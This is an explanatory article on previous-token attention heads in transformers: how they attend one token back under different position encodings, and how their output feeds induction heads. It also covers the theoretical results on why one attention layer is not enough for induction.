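# Previous-token heads: how a transformer looks one token back and records what it finds

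## What a previous-token head does in an induction circuit

A previous-token head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. At each position in a text, it copies information about the previous token and adds it to the model's information about the current one. This operation is simple, and it matters mostly because a component in a later layer uses the result. The two components form an induction circuit, which lets the model continue a pattern that has already occurred once in the same text. If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" early in a story, the circuit raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears, even if the next word turns out to be "Potter".

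Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* after analysing very small attention-only transformers, which lack the feed-forward (MLP) layers of an ordinary language model. These models had at most two layers, typically with 12 attention heads each. The circuit has since become a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses it as a case study in three chapters.

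### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in the 2021 models. Each token z enters the model as a vector, its token embedding e(z). From then on the model keeps one vector for every position in the sequence, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. After two layers, the vector at position t is

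x_t = e(z_t) + (output of the first layer at t) + (output of the second layer at t)

Some models also add a vector for the token's position. Because layers only add to the residual stream, a later layer can still read what an earlier one wrote, unless a layer in between has added the negative of it.

In a transformer, MLP layers work on each position separately, and only attention layers move information between positions. So if the vector at position t contains any information about the token at t−1, an attention head moved it there.

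### One attention head, written out

The heads of an attention layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. A head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which training sets. At position t it works like this:

1. It forms a query at the current position, q_t = W_Q x_t, and a key at every position, k_j = W_K x_j.
2. It computes an attention score for each position, s_tj = q_t · k_j / √d_head, where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. A causal mask sets the score to −∞ for every position later than t, so the head cannot draw on tokens that the model has yet to predict.
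3. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one: A_tj = exp(s_tj) / Σ_i exp(s_ti). These weights are the attention pattern.
4. It forms a value at every position, v_j = W_V x_j, averages the values using the weights, and multiplies the average by W_O. The layer adds the result to x_t.

Queries and keys affect the outcome only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, which Elhage and colleagues called the QK circuit. This circuit determines where the head attends. Values and outputs matter only through W_OV = W_O W_V, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies and in what form it writes it. If we run an attention-only model, record its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, layer normalisation aside.

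The QK circuit of a previous-token head must produce nearly the same attention pattern on any text, with a weight close to one on position t−1 and close to zero everywhere else. The OV circuit then acts almost entirely on the vector at position t−1. In the first layer of a model that keeps positional information out of the residual stream, the head's output at position t is close to W_OV e(z_{t−1}), a remapped version of the previous token's embedding e(z_{t−1}).

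Heads are also narrow. The 2021 models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and a single head could read from only 64 of those dimensions and write to only 64. Different heads can therefore use different subspaces (sets of directions in the stream) without interfering with each other. But whatever a previous-token head passes on about a token, which could be any of 50,000 in the vocabulary, has to fit into 64 numbers.

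### The sequence "A B C A"

Suppose the model has read A, B, C and then A again. The sequence begins, as in the 2021 models, with a special BOS ("beginning of sequence") token. If the first-layer head attends perfectly to the preceding position, and one ignores all the other heads, the residual stream after the first layer looks like this:

| Position | Current token | Residual stream after the first layer | In words |
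|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | e(A) + W_OV e(BOS) | A, preceded by the start |
| 2 | B | e(B) + W_OV e(A) | B, preceded by A |
| 3 | C | e(C) + W_OV e(B) | C, preceded by B |
| 4 | A | e(A) + W_OV e(C) | A, preceded by C |

The second term in each row is the shifted token information. The second-layer head, the induction head, has to predict what follows the A at position 4. Its query comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the shifted token information, so the query matches positions whose preceding token was A. Position 2 is the only match, so the head puts its attention weight there. Its OV circuit then copies that position's current token, B, into the stream at position 4 in a form that raises the model's score for B as the next token.

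The induction head uses both terms at position 2. It attends to that position because of the mark "preceded by A", and it takes the content from e(B). The head should not attend to position 1, even though the token there is A, because the token before it was the start of the sequence.

The share of attention the head gives position 2 depends on the match score and the length of the context. Suppose the matching position scores 8 and all others score 0. Among the five positions here, counting BOS, position 2 gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 4), or more than 99.8% of the attention. In a full context of 2,048 tokens, the length that the 2021 models could handle, the same score would get only 59%, with the rest spread over 2,047 irrelevant positions. A mark that is strong enough for the head to find in a short text can therefore be too faint in a long one.

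When the current token had no earlier copy, as at position 3, the induction heads in the 2021 models attended to the BOS token and contributed almost nothing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined an induction head purely by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). Induction heads pass this test even though it is a hard one, since knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens.

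### K-composition

When a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote, researchers speak of K-composition. In the example, the induction head's key matrix W_K reads the subspace into which the previous-token head's W_O writes. Marking the induction head's own matrices with a prime, its score from position t to position j contains the term

e(z_t)ᵀ (W′_Qᵀ W′_K W_OV) e(z_{j−1})

The bracket compares the current token with the token before position j. For the circuit to work, this term must be large when the two tokens are the same and small otherwise. Three matrices from two different heads must therefore work together to do the matching. Later heads can also build queries or values from earlier heads' outputs (Q-composition and V-composition), but in the small models of 2021, the induction heads worked through K-composition with a previous-token head.

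This makes attention patterns easy to misread. A person who inspected only the induction head would see it attend from the second A to B, but nothing about the token B itself explains why. The head attends there because a previous-token head in the layer below copied information about the first A, the token just before B, into B's position.

The two heads are of little use for this purpose without each other, so one might expect them to appear together in training. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a clear example in a small model trained on a synthetic copying task. At about training step 200, the loss dropped as the first-layer heads became previous-token heads and the second-layer heads became induction heads.

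### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the stream at B's position contains e(B) and perhaps positional information, but nothing about A. A first-layer head at the second A can attend to another A, or to tokens that tend to go with A in general. It cannot single out the token that came after A in this text, because no key carries that information yet.

One-layer models rely on what Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, which are fixed associations between an earlier token, the current token and a likely next one. Skip-trigrams occasionally come close to induction. In the models' vocabulary, " Ralph" with a leading space was one token, while "Ralph" without the space was split into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" could attend back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". This works only because the earlier token already contains the continuation.

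Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation directly in 2022. They changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at position j with the key at position j−1 in a learned proportion. This provides the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. Ordinary one-layer models had never developed induction heads or much in-context learning (the ability to predict better as a text goes on). With the blended keys, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

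Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that for a one-layer transformer to solve the task on sequences of length n, the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. The proof turns the model into a two-player game. Alice holds k secret bits, and Bob wants to learn one that he chooses. They build a sequence by placing one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits. Bob's symbol is a question mark before the bit he wants and 0 before every other bit, and the sequence ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task outputs the bit Bob wants at the end.

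But a one-layer head's output at the final position is a weighted average, and Alice's tokens contribute to it through sums that do not depend on Bob's tokens. She can round those sums and send them to Bob in a message whose length is proportional to heads × dimension × precision, and he can compute the rest. Bob needs a message of at least k bits to be able to recover whichever bit he chooses, so that product must grow at least in proportion to k. The argument does not apply to two layers, because the first layer mixes each of Alice's bits with the symbol before it. A fixed number of heads and dimensions is then enough, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

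The theorem constrains the product of heads, dimensions and precision, but no single factor alone. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) makes the same point about this whole family of results. The theorem also barely constrains models of the size used in 2021. With twelve heads and 768 dimensions, and assuming 16 bits of precision, the product is about 147,000, while the context is only 2,048 tokens. The blended-key experiment is better evidence for why those particular one-layer models had no induction heads.

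### Deciding which heads count

Researchers usually pick out previous-token heads with a score, the average of A_{t,t−1} over many positions: how much attention, on average, the head gives to the position just before. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, a study from November 2026, measured it on 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each sequence repeated once. Random tokens ensure that a high score reflects position rather than a liking for certain words. They called a head a previous-token head if it scored above 0.5. Chance on this test is about 0.008, and the two clearest heads in one of their 12-layer models, L1H8 and L4H9, scored 0.99 and 0.96. (Layers there count from zero, so neither head is in the first layer. A previous-token head only has to come before the induction head that uses it.)

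The cut-off is a convention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sets it at 0.20 and measures attention on the inputs of a particular task, only from the position where the model makes its prediction. It also requires that no rival description fit the head nearly as well. A head that scores 0.3 could pass this test and fail the one used by Fittschen and colleagues. The first-layer head in the original 2021 example attended mainly to the previous token, but also, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the token two positions back. The score uses only the attention pattern, so a head could score 0.99 and write nothing that any later head reads.

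### Where position comes from

"One place back" means something only if the model has information about order. Attention without it has none. As Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows, shuffling the input of an unmasked attention layer merely shuffles its output in the same way, so no head could tell the preceding token from any other. Designers have dealt with this in several ways, and the choice affects how a head can produce a one-back pattern:

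- GPT-2 and its relatives learn a positional embedding p_t for each position and add it to the token embedding before the first layer, so the residual stream itself carries position.
- The models of Elhage and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves, added only at the point where a head computes its queries and keys. Position influenced where heads looked and never entered the stream.
- Rotary encoding, which Wang (2026), in *ConvPE*, describes as widely adopted in modern large language models, rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. The encoding then affects a score only through the distance between two positions.
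- Some layers have no position encoding and get their sense of order from the causal mask and the structure of the model. Wang gives the global-attention layers of Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, as an example.

Induction does not strictly need a previous-token head if the residual stream carries positional information. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another route in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its positional embedding. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

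The simple account of "A B C A" assumes that the first-layer head attends exactly one position back, whatever the tokens are. How does position information make that possible? The account also assumes that the induction head can distinguish "preceded by A" from a plain A. What do the previous-token head's output matrices write that allows this? Finally, it leaves out the other heads, which add to the same 768 numbers. How cleanly can a person or a later layer still read the written token in a small trained model?

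## How position information can make a head look exactly one token back

A first-layer head has only the token embeddings and the model's position encoding to work with. Learned positions, as in GPT-2, are the easiest case to write out, because the vector that enters the first layer is a plain sum:

x_t = e(z_t) + p_t

### Four terms in the attention score

Let M stand for W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_head, the QK circuit with the usual scaling included. The head's score from position t to position j is x_tᵀ M x_j. Both vectors are sums of two parts, so the score has four terms:

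s_tj = e(z_t)ᵀ M e(z_j) + e(z_t)ᵀ M p_j + p_tᵀ M e(z_j) + p_tᵀ M p_j

- The token-token term compares the two tokens. It has the same value wherever in the text these two tokens stand.
- The token-position term lets the current token favour certain places in the sequence, such as position 5. That favourite stays at position 5 when the current token turns up somewhere else.
- The position-token term lets the current position favour certain tokens, but it gives every copy of a token the same score.
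- The position-position term depends on t and j and on nothing else.

Only the position-position term can pick out t−1 for every t on any text. Its values form a square table, with a row for each current position t and a column for each attended position j. The diagonal entries are for positions attending to themselves. In a previous-token head, the largest entry in every row is one step below the diagonal, at column t−1.

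The other three terms don't have to be zero. Adding the same number to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output, so these terms interfere only if they differ between attended positions. If they differ by up to 3, the position-position term has to favor t−1 by an extra 3 to compensate. Training can keep these differences small by making W_Q and W_K read mainly from directions in which the position vectors vary and the token embeddings do not.

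### How far ahead the previous position must be

Suppose the head can see n positions, gives one of them a score that is higher by g, and gives all the others the same score. Softmax then assigns the favoured position a weight of e^g / (e^g + n − 1). Setting this equal to 1−ε and solving for g gives the score gap that the head needs:

g = ln((n−1)(1−ε)/ε)

| Visible positions | Gap for 60% of the attention | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
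|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 256 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 12.2 |

The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the context length, so going from 256 positions to 2,048 raises it by about 2.1. But as with the induction head, a fixed gap produces less attention to the previous token as the context grows. With a gap of 6, the previous token gets 61% of the attention at position 256 and only 16% at position 2,048.

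In a head with 64 dimensions, the score is the dot product of query and key divided by 8. A score gap of 10.1 therefore requires the previous token's key to have a dot product with the query about 81 larger than the other keys have. This happens if the query and that key both have length 9 and point in the same direction, and all the other keys are at right angles to the query.

### A separate entry for each pair of neighbours

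Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, wrote down a matrix with its peak in the right place. They studied a two-layer transformer with one full-width head per layer and fixed the query matrix at the identity, so that W_K alone determines the scores. For sequences of length T they set

W_K = Σ p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ, summed from t = 2 to T

This matrix is an associative memory in which each term of the sum stores one pair of neighbouring positions. For T = 4 the matrix is p_2 p_1ᵀ + p_3 p_2ᵀ + p_4 p_3ᵀ. If the position vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other, a query containing p_3 selects the middle term and leaves p_2ᵀ, which matches only the key at position 2. The position-position score is therefore 1 for the previous position and 0 for every other. If the token embeddings are also orthogonal to the position vectors, the other three terms of the attention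 score are zero. Multiplying W_K by 10.1 then gives the previous token 99% of the attention in a sequence of 256 tokens.

In their simplified model, Bietti and colleagues used frozen random vectors, which are only nearly orthogonal. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d, or 0.09 for d = 128, the size they mostly used. The score of a wrong position adds up hundreds of these small errors. By a rough calculation, with the token embeddings included, these scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √(4/d + 4T/d²). For d = 128 and their sequence length of 256, this is 0.31, against a score of about 1 for the right position. With up to 255 wrong positions, one will sometimes score higher than the right one, and scaling up the matrix doesn't help because it magnifies the errors along with the signal. At d = 1,024 the standard deviation would fall to 0.07.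 The plain sum is therefore a good description of what the head has to store when d is large, but it works less well at the size used in the experiment. Trained weights can differ from it, and in training the entries for early positions formed much faster than those for late ones.

An ordinary attention head has far less room. Its 64 dimensions can hold at most 64 mutually orthogonal keys, while a context of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours. The head cannot store all these pairs separately without interference between them. It would also have to learn them one at a time, because learning the pair (17, 16) would not help with the pair (1,017, 1,016). It therefore needs a single rule that holds for all positions.

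### One rotation for every position

Sinusoidal positions provide such a rule, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021. Take one frequency ω and let

p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt)

This is a point on a circle that moves forward by ω radians with each token. Moving back one position means turning the point back by ω, and the turn is the same whether t is 5 or 1,500. So a single 2×2 rotation matrix R satisfies R p_t = p_{t−1} for every t. If the QK circuit applies R to the query's position and compares the result with the position of each key, the score is

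(R p_t) · p_j = cos(ω(t−1)) cos(ωj) + sin(ω(t−1)) sin(ωj) = cos(ω(t−1−j))

This reaches its maximum of 1 at j = t−1. Four numbers in a matrix replace 2,047 separate entries. A head with 64 dimensions has room for 32 sine-cosine pairs at different frequencies, and its position-position score is a weighted sum of the 32 cosines, all of which peak at the previous token.

The same argument works for any other offset. A head that turns the query's position twice as far looks two tokens back. Yet Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token and none that attend two back. They guessed that two previous-token heads in successive layers already supply whatever is useful about the token two back.

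Written out for their own models, which keep position out of the residual stream, the queries, keys and values are:

q_t = W_Q (x_t + p_t)
k_j = W_K (x_j + p_j)
v_j = W_V x_j

The score still has its four terms, and the rotation works as before. But the value contains no position, so the first-layer head copies only the previous token. In a model like GPT-2, the value is W_V (e(z_j) + p_j), so the head also writes a remapped p_{t−1} unless W_V filters it out. Adding the sinusoids in every layer also lets a second-layer head look one token back as easily as a first-layer head.

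When a model learns its position vectors, the rotation argument applies only if training makes them sinusoidal or nearly so. Elhage and colleagues stated this as an assumption.

### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding builds the rotation into the architecture. It splits each query and key of a 64-dimensional head into 32 pairs of coordinates and turns pair k at position t by the angle t·g_k. In the standard version, g_k = 10,000^(−2(k−1)/64), so the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by little more than a ten-thousandth of a radian. The score becomes

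s_tj = q_tᵀ R^(j−t) k_j / √d_head

where R turns every pair by one step. Position now multiplies the content of the query and key, whereas the earlier schemes added it. The score no longer splits into a token part and a position part, and it isn't obvious that any choice of weights can make the tokens irrelevant.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, proved that some choice can. By their definition, a head can learn a previous-token pattern if, for any tolerance ε > 0 and any fixed maximum length N, it can attend to the preceding position with a weight above 1−ε throughout the sequence. Their Theorem 5.3 states that a head with rotary encoding can do this. The proof in their appendix constructs such a head, beginning with a single pair of coordinates that turns by g per token and leaving out the factor √d_head:

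1. Give every position the same query, some nonzero vector ψ. Give every position the same key as well, namely ψ turned forward by one step, g.
2. After the encoding, the query at position t is ψ turned by tg, and the key at position j is ψ turned by (j+1)g. The angle between them is (t−1−j)g, so the score is ‖ψ‖² cos((t−1−j)g).
3. At j = t−1 the angle is zero and the score is ‖ψ‖². At every other position the score is strictly lower. The reason is that π is irrational, so if g is a rational number such as 1, no whole number of steps ever adds up to a whole number of turns.
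4. The attention weight is A_{t,t−1} = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(‖ψ‖²(cos((t−1−j)g) − 1))), with the sum running over all the other visible positions. Every exponent is negative, so making ψ longer pushes the sum towards zero and the weight towards one.

With more pairs of coordinates, the same construction applies to each pair at its own frequency. Barbero and colleagues found a previous-token head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a 2024 language model, and report that the model learns a construction very similar to theirs.

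The problem with step 4 is that ψ may have to be extremely long. Let r be the distance back from the current token. At one radian per token, the score is proportional to cos(r−1). Since 6 radians is nearly a full turn, the token seven positions back scores 0.96 of the peak, and tokens at some other distances score much closer to it. The table compares the fastest pair alone with an equal mix of the eight fastest pairs, both scaled so that the previous token scores 1.

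| Distance back | Fastest pair alone | Eight fastest pairs, equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the current token) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 1 (the previous token) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.96 | about 0 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.44 |
| 711 | 0.999999998 | 0.16 |

A lemma in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) bounds how much attention the previous token receives when a head uses only one frequency. If the scores are β cos(r−1), where β is the overall strength, the previous token receives at least 1 − N·exp(−βΔ_N) of the attention, where Δ_N is the smallest value of 1 − cos u over whole numbers u from 1 to N. For N = 256, the minimum is about 0.00016, at u = 44, so the bound guarantees 99% attention only once β reaches about 65,000. For N = 2,048, the minimum is at u = 710, and the same guarantee requires a β of nearly seven billion. The lemma also limits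 the error in what the head copies. With 99% of the attention on the previous token, each coordinate of the averaged value is off by at most 1% of that coordinate's range.

Mixing frequencies removes the problem, because at a distance where one pair has almost completed a turn, the others are elsewhere on their circles. In the eight-pair mix, the current token and the token two back have the next-highest scores after the previous token. A total strength of about 40 is enough to give the previous token 99% of the attention against those two. The slower pairs do reduce the previous token's lead over its immediate neighbours, from 0.46 to 0.13, so a head needs fast pairs to separate neighbours and some slower ones to rule out distant tokens that would otherwise score almost as high.

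Finite precision sets a different kind of limit. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) analyses transformers that round every number to a fixed format. In such a model, attention can select one position exactly if the gap between its score and every other score is large enough that e^(−gap) rounds to zero. In the common half-precision format, this takes a gap of about 17. The paper shows that conventional rotary encoding can look a fixed number of steps back as long as it maintains this gap, so it works only up to a length that depends on the precision. Barbero and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, since it fixes N in advance and allows ψ to grow.

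Jerad and colleagues also trained transformers on small formal languages, with seven settings of the rotary frequencies. One task was to decide whether a string ends in a given symbol, which requires looking one place back from the end. At six of the seven settings, rotary models stayed perfect up to greater lengths on average than models without position encoding. At all seven, they did worse than those models at deciding whether a string starts with a given symbol. The encoding that makes it easy to look at a neighbouring token can apparently make it harder to look at a distant one.

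### Queries and keys that ignore the token

The rotary construction gives every token the same query and the same key. A real head computes both from the residual stream, which in the first layer contains a different embedding for each token. The head therefore needs some component that all tokens share. The lemma on one-frequency heads assumes a constant in the stream that every layer preserves. Bias vectors in the query and key computation, which Jerad and colleagues include in their definition, would also work.

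Trained models seem to find the shared component in the embeddings themselves. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, examined heads with a fixed offset in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, all released in 2024. (The "slash" is the diagonal line that such a head draws in a picture of its attention pattern.) Token embeddings in these models lie roughly on a cone, which means that they all lean towards one common axis. The query and key matrices of these heads project the embeddings onto that axis, so the vectors come out nearly the same for every token. Once they are constant, the score depends on distance alone:

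s(r) = Σ A_k cos(g_k r + φ_k)

The weights determine the amplitudes A_k and phases φ_k. For a previous-token head, the phases must line up so that the sum peaks at r = 1. The pattern also appeared on random prompts, as expected if it doesn't depend on the tokens.

Cheng and colleagues then proved that training can produce such heads. In a shallow attention-only transformer with rotary encoding, gradient descent on an in-context regression task leads to heads with a fixed offset if the embeddings lie on a cone and the frequencies meet a certain condition. The proof shows that these two conditions are sufficient in that setting, but not that they are necessary.

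In real models the shared component is only approximately constant, which affects how a head uses its slow pairs. In L1H8 and L4H9, the two heads from Fittschen and colleagues, the queries and keys are 97–98% constant across tokens. Most of the constant comes from a vector that the first MLP layer writes at every position, so an attention-only model would need another source. The eight fastest pairs of coordinates locate the previous token, and removing them lowers the head's previous-token score to 0.08. The twelve slowest pairs barely rotate over short distances and add roughly the same negative number to every attention score. Removing them lowers the previous-token score to 0.75.

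That second result occurs because the strength of the constant varies from position to position. If it were the same everywhere, the slow pairs would add the same number to every score, and softmax would ignore it. A stronger constant magnifies all of a key's scores. If the fast pairs give the token two back a positive score, a strong key there can outscore a weaker key at the previous position. The slow pairs prevent this by shifting the whole curve down until the score is positive only at a distance of one. At other distances the score is zero or negative, so a stronger key can't make it positive.

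Fittschen and colleagues tested this account by writing two such heads into a randomly initialised model by hand. They set the phases of the fast pairs so that the score peaks one token back, and chose the slow pairs to cancel the fast pairs' score at a distance of two. The heads attended to the previous token with average weights of 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.68 without the slow-pair term. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that low frequencies contribute little to the pattern in their larger models. The two findings may be compatible, because slow pairs do not affect where the peak lies and matter only to the extent that the keys vary in strength.

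*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) also uses constant keys in a theoretical construction, for a head that reads whichever position the input specifies rather than always the previous one. Because the keys are identical, only position can make the head favor one token over another, and the head provably cannot count as symbolic, the paper's term for heads that follow the tokens themselves.

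### Encodings that score distance directly

Instead of encoding position geometrically, some models add a number to each attention score based on the distance between the tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compares two well-known versions of this method with sinusoidal and rotary encoding. The T5 language model learns a table with one number per distance, except that very long distances share an entry. In T5, a previous-token head needs only a large number at distance one. Theorists like this kind of encoding because it makes proofs short. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), for instance, each head has a constant query and a key of zero, and the encoding adds a fixed bonus at exactly one distance.

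ALiBi, the other version, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance. This favours recent tokens, and the current token most of all. If the score depends only on position, the weights fall off geometrically from the current token backwards, and in a long context the previous token can never receive more than a quarter of the attention. A scheme can therefore encode relative position without letting a head single out the previous token by position alone.

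### What a head cannot do without positions

If a model has no position encoding, only the token-token term remains. Barbero and colleagues prove in their Proposition 5.2 that a first-layer head then cannot learn a previous-token pattern. The three-token sequence BOS, A, A is enough to show this. The two copies of A have identical keys, so they receive identical scores from the last position. BOS also receives some attention, because softmax never gives exactly zero to a finite score. Each copy of A therefore gets less than half of the attention, and no choice of weights can raise the middle token's share to 1−ε.

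Repeated tokens are a bigger problem in longer texts. If the previous token is a comma and the head can see ten commas, the last comma gets at most a tenth of the attention. Even in random sequences without repeats, the previous position gets no more attention on average than any other earlier token.

Barbero and colleagues stress that the proposition concerns a head working on its own. The causal mask still leaves a trace of position that later layers can use. A head that spreads its attention evenly over t positions gives BOS a weight of 1/t, so the amount of BOS in its output indicates the current token's position. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of a model without position encoding, using its attention and MLP together, can recover each token's absolute position and write it into the residual stream. Heads from the second layer on can then compute attention scores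 that depend on relative distance. In the models Kazemnejad and colleagues trained without position encoding, the attention patterns were more like those of models with T5's distance table than those of models with the other encodings.

Without position encoding, the previous-token head cannot be in the first layer, so the induction head that reads its output cannot come before the third. The standard induction circuit therefore needs at least three layers instead of two.

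### The first position

The first position in a sequence has no predecessor, so formal treatments either leave it out or handle it as a special case. Bietti and colleagues start their sum at t = 2. *WavePrune* (2026), a study of rotary encoding, counts only positions that have a target when it defines a fixed-offset head. For an offset of one, the attention weight must reach 1−ε on a large enough share of the positions from the second onwards. In the temporal logic that Jerad and colleagues use, a statement about the previous symbol is false at the first position.

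An attention head always attends to something, because its weights must sum to one. At the first position, the causal mask leaves only that position to attend to, so it gets a weight of 1 whatever its score. The head then copies the first token into its own position, as if the token had come before itself.

If every sequence begins with BOS, this does no harm. The BOS position is marked "preceded by BOS", but BOS never occurs again, so no later token looks for that mark. In a sequence that starts directly with A, B, C, A, position 1 is falsely marked "preceded by A", and position 2 correctly carries the same mark. At the final A, an induction head that uses only this mark finds two equally good matches and splits its attention between them. Half of its output promotes B, the correct continuation, and the other half promotes A.

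## What the head has to write, and why it must be kept apart from the current token

A previous-token head must attend to the previous token and add a vector to the residual stream at the current token's position. The induction head in the next layer must be able to distinguish that vector from everything else at the current position.

### The stream after the first layer

Take a model that adds position vectors to its token embeddings and has a single head in the first layer. After that layer, the vector at position t is

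x_t = e(z_t) + p_t + Σ A_tj W_OV (e(z_j) + p_j), summed over all j ≤ t

The terms e(z_t) and p_t were present before the head ran, and the sum is the head's output. If the head puts all its attention on position t−1, the sum reduces to W_OV e(z_{t−1}) + W_OV p_{t−1}. A layer with several heads has one such sum for each head.

If some of the head's attention falls on tokens other than the previous one, it writes a blend. With 90% of its weight on the previous token and 10% on the current one, it adds 0.9 W_OV e(z_{t−1}) + 0.1 W_OV e(z_t), plus the matching position terms, so every token is also faintly marked as its own predecessor. The blending is most extreme at the start of training, when attention is nearly uniform and position t receives a share of about 1/t from every token so far. Bietti and colleagues worked out that an otherwise finished induction head using such marks would attend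 to every position from the first A onwards, because each carries some of the mark "preceded by A". The model would then probably predict A itself.

The copied position terms arise only if the stream carries position, and even then W_OV can filter them out. If a head has 64 dimensions and the stream has 768, W_OV maps at least 704 directions to zero, and training can place the position vectors mostly in those directions. Bietti and colleagues send both tokens and positions through the OV circuit in their general equations, but they assume that only the token gets through in the step where training forms the previous-token head.

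The standard induction circuit does not need the copied position p_{t−1}, but the position p_t that was already there can help break ties. In the text A B A C A, both B and C carry the mark "preceded by A". Sanford and colleagues define the induction task as finding the token after the most recent earlier copy, so the right answer is C. An induction head that uses only the mark splits its attention evenly between B and C. It needs a small additional preference for later positions to select C.

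### Why two tokens have to meet at one position

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that two layers are needed because B and the second A share no information at first. Sanford and colleagues formalize this by proving a lower bound on the size of one-layer transformers.

The theorem covers much more than ordinary attention layers. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and any function can turn the heads' outputs into a prediction. So neither a better position encoding nor an MLP after the attention layer gets around the bound. The proof needs only three symbols, so the size of the vocabulary isn't the obstacle either. In all these models, the key and value at position j depend on no token except the one at j. A previous-token head removes this restriction for the layers after it.

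Recognising Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, shares this property with induction, according to a similar communication argument cited in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025).

In 2023, Bietti and colleagues found a large gap in practice between one-layer and two-layer models. They trained small transformers, with MLPs and one head per layer, on sequences of characters. Within each sequence, a few trigger characters were each always followed by the same character, but these successors changed from one sequence to the next. From a trigger's second occurrence onwards, the two-layer model predicted the successor with more than 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and with 95% accuracy if they varied. The one-layer model reached about 55%. The theorem probably does not rule out a better one-layer solution for a model with 128 dimensions and sequences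 of only 256 tokens, but training did not find one.

### What goes wrong if the head copies the embedding unchanged

The simplest record of the previous token would be its embedding. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with e(A) = (1,0,0), e(B) = (0,1,0) and e(C) = (0,0,1), and the text is again A B C A. If we ignore positions and the BOS token, and W_OV is the identity matrix, the stream at each position is the sum of the current and previous embeddings. The induction head at the second A then attends to positions whose vectors contain e(A).

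A head that remaps instead can use a stream with six coordinates. The embeddings occupy the first three, and W_OV moves them into the last three, so W_OV e(A) = (0,0,0,1,0,0). The induction head now compares the first three coordinates of the query with the last three of each key.

| Position | Token (previous token) | Stream with an unchanged copy | Match with A | Stream with a remapped copy | Match with A |
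|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (none) | (1,0,0) | 1 | (1,0,0,0,0,0) | 0 |
| 2 | B (A) | (1,1,0) | 1 | (0,1,0,1,0,0) | 1 |
| 3 | C (B) | (0,1,1) | 0 | (0,0,1,0,1,0) | 0 |
| 4 | A (C) | (1,0,1) | 1 | (1,0,0,0,0,1) | 0 |

With the unchanged copy, three positions match equally well: the earlier A, the B that follows it, and the current position itself. The head cannot distinguish a position that holds A from one that follows A. Better query and key matrices would not help, because addition ignores order. "B preceded by A" and "A preceded by B" both become (1,1,0), and no later layer can separate two identical vectors. The values have the same problem. Even if the head attended only to position 2, it would copy (1,1,0) and promote A as strongly as B.

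The remapped embeddings as a group have to be kept separate from the original embeddings as a group. It isn't enough for each copy to differ from its own original. Suppose W_OV turns e(A) into e(B), e(B) into e(C), and e(C) into e(A). A query for "preceded by A" then has to match e(B). In the text A C B A, it matches at C, which does follow A, but also at B, whose own embedding is e(B). With three tokens and no overlap at all between the two groups, the separation takes six dimensions.

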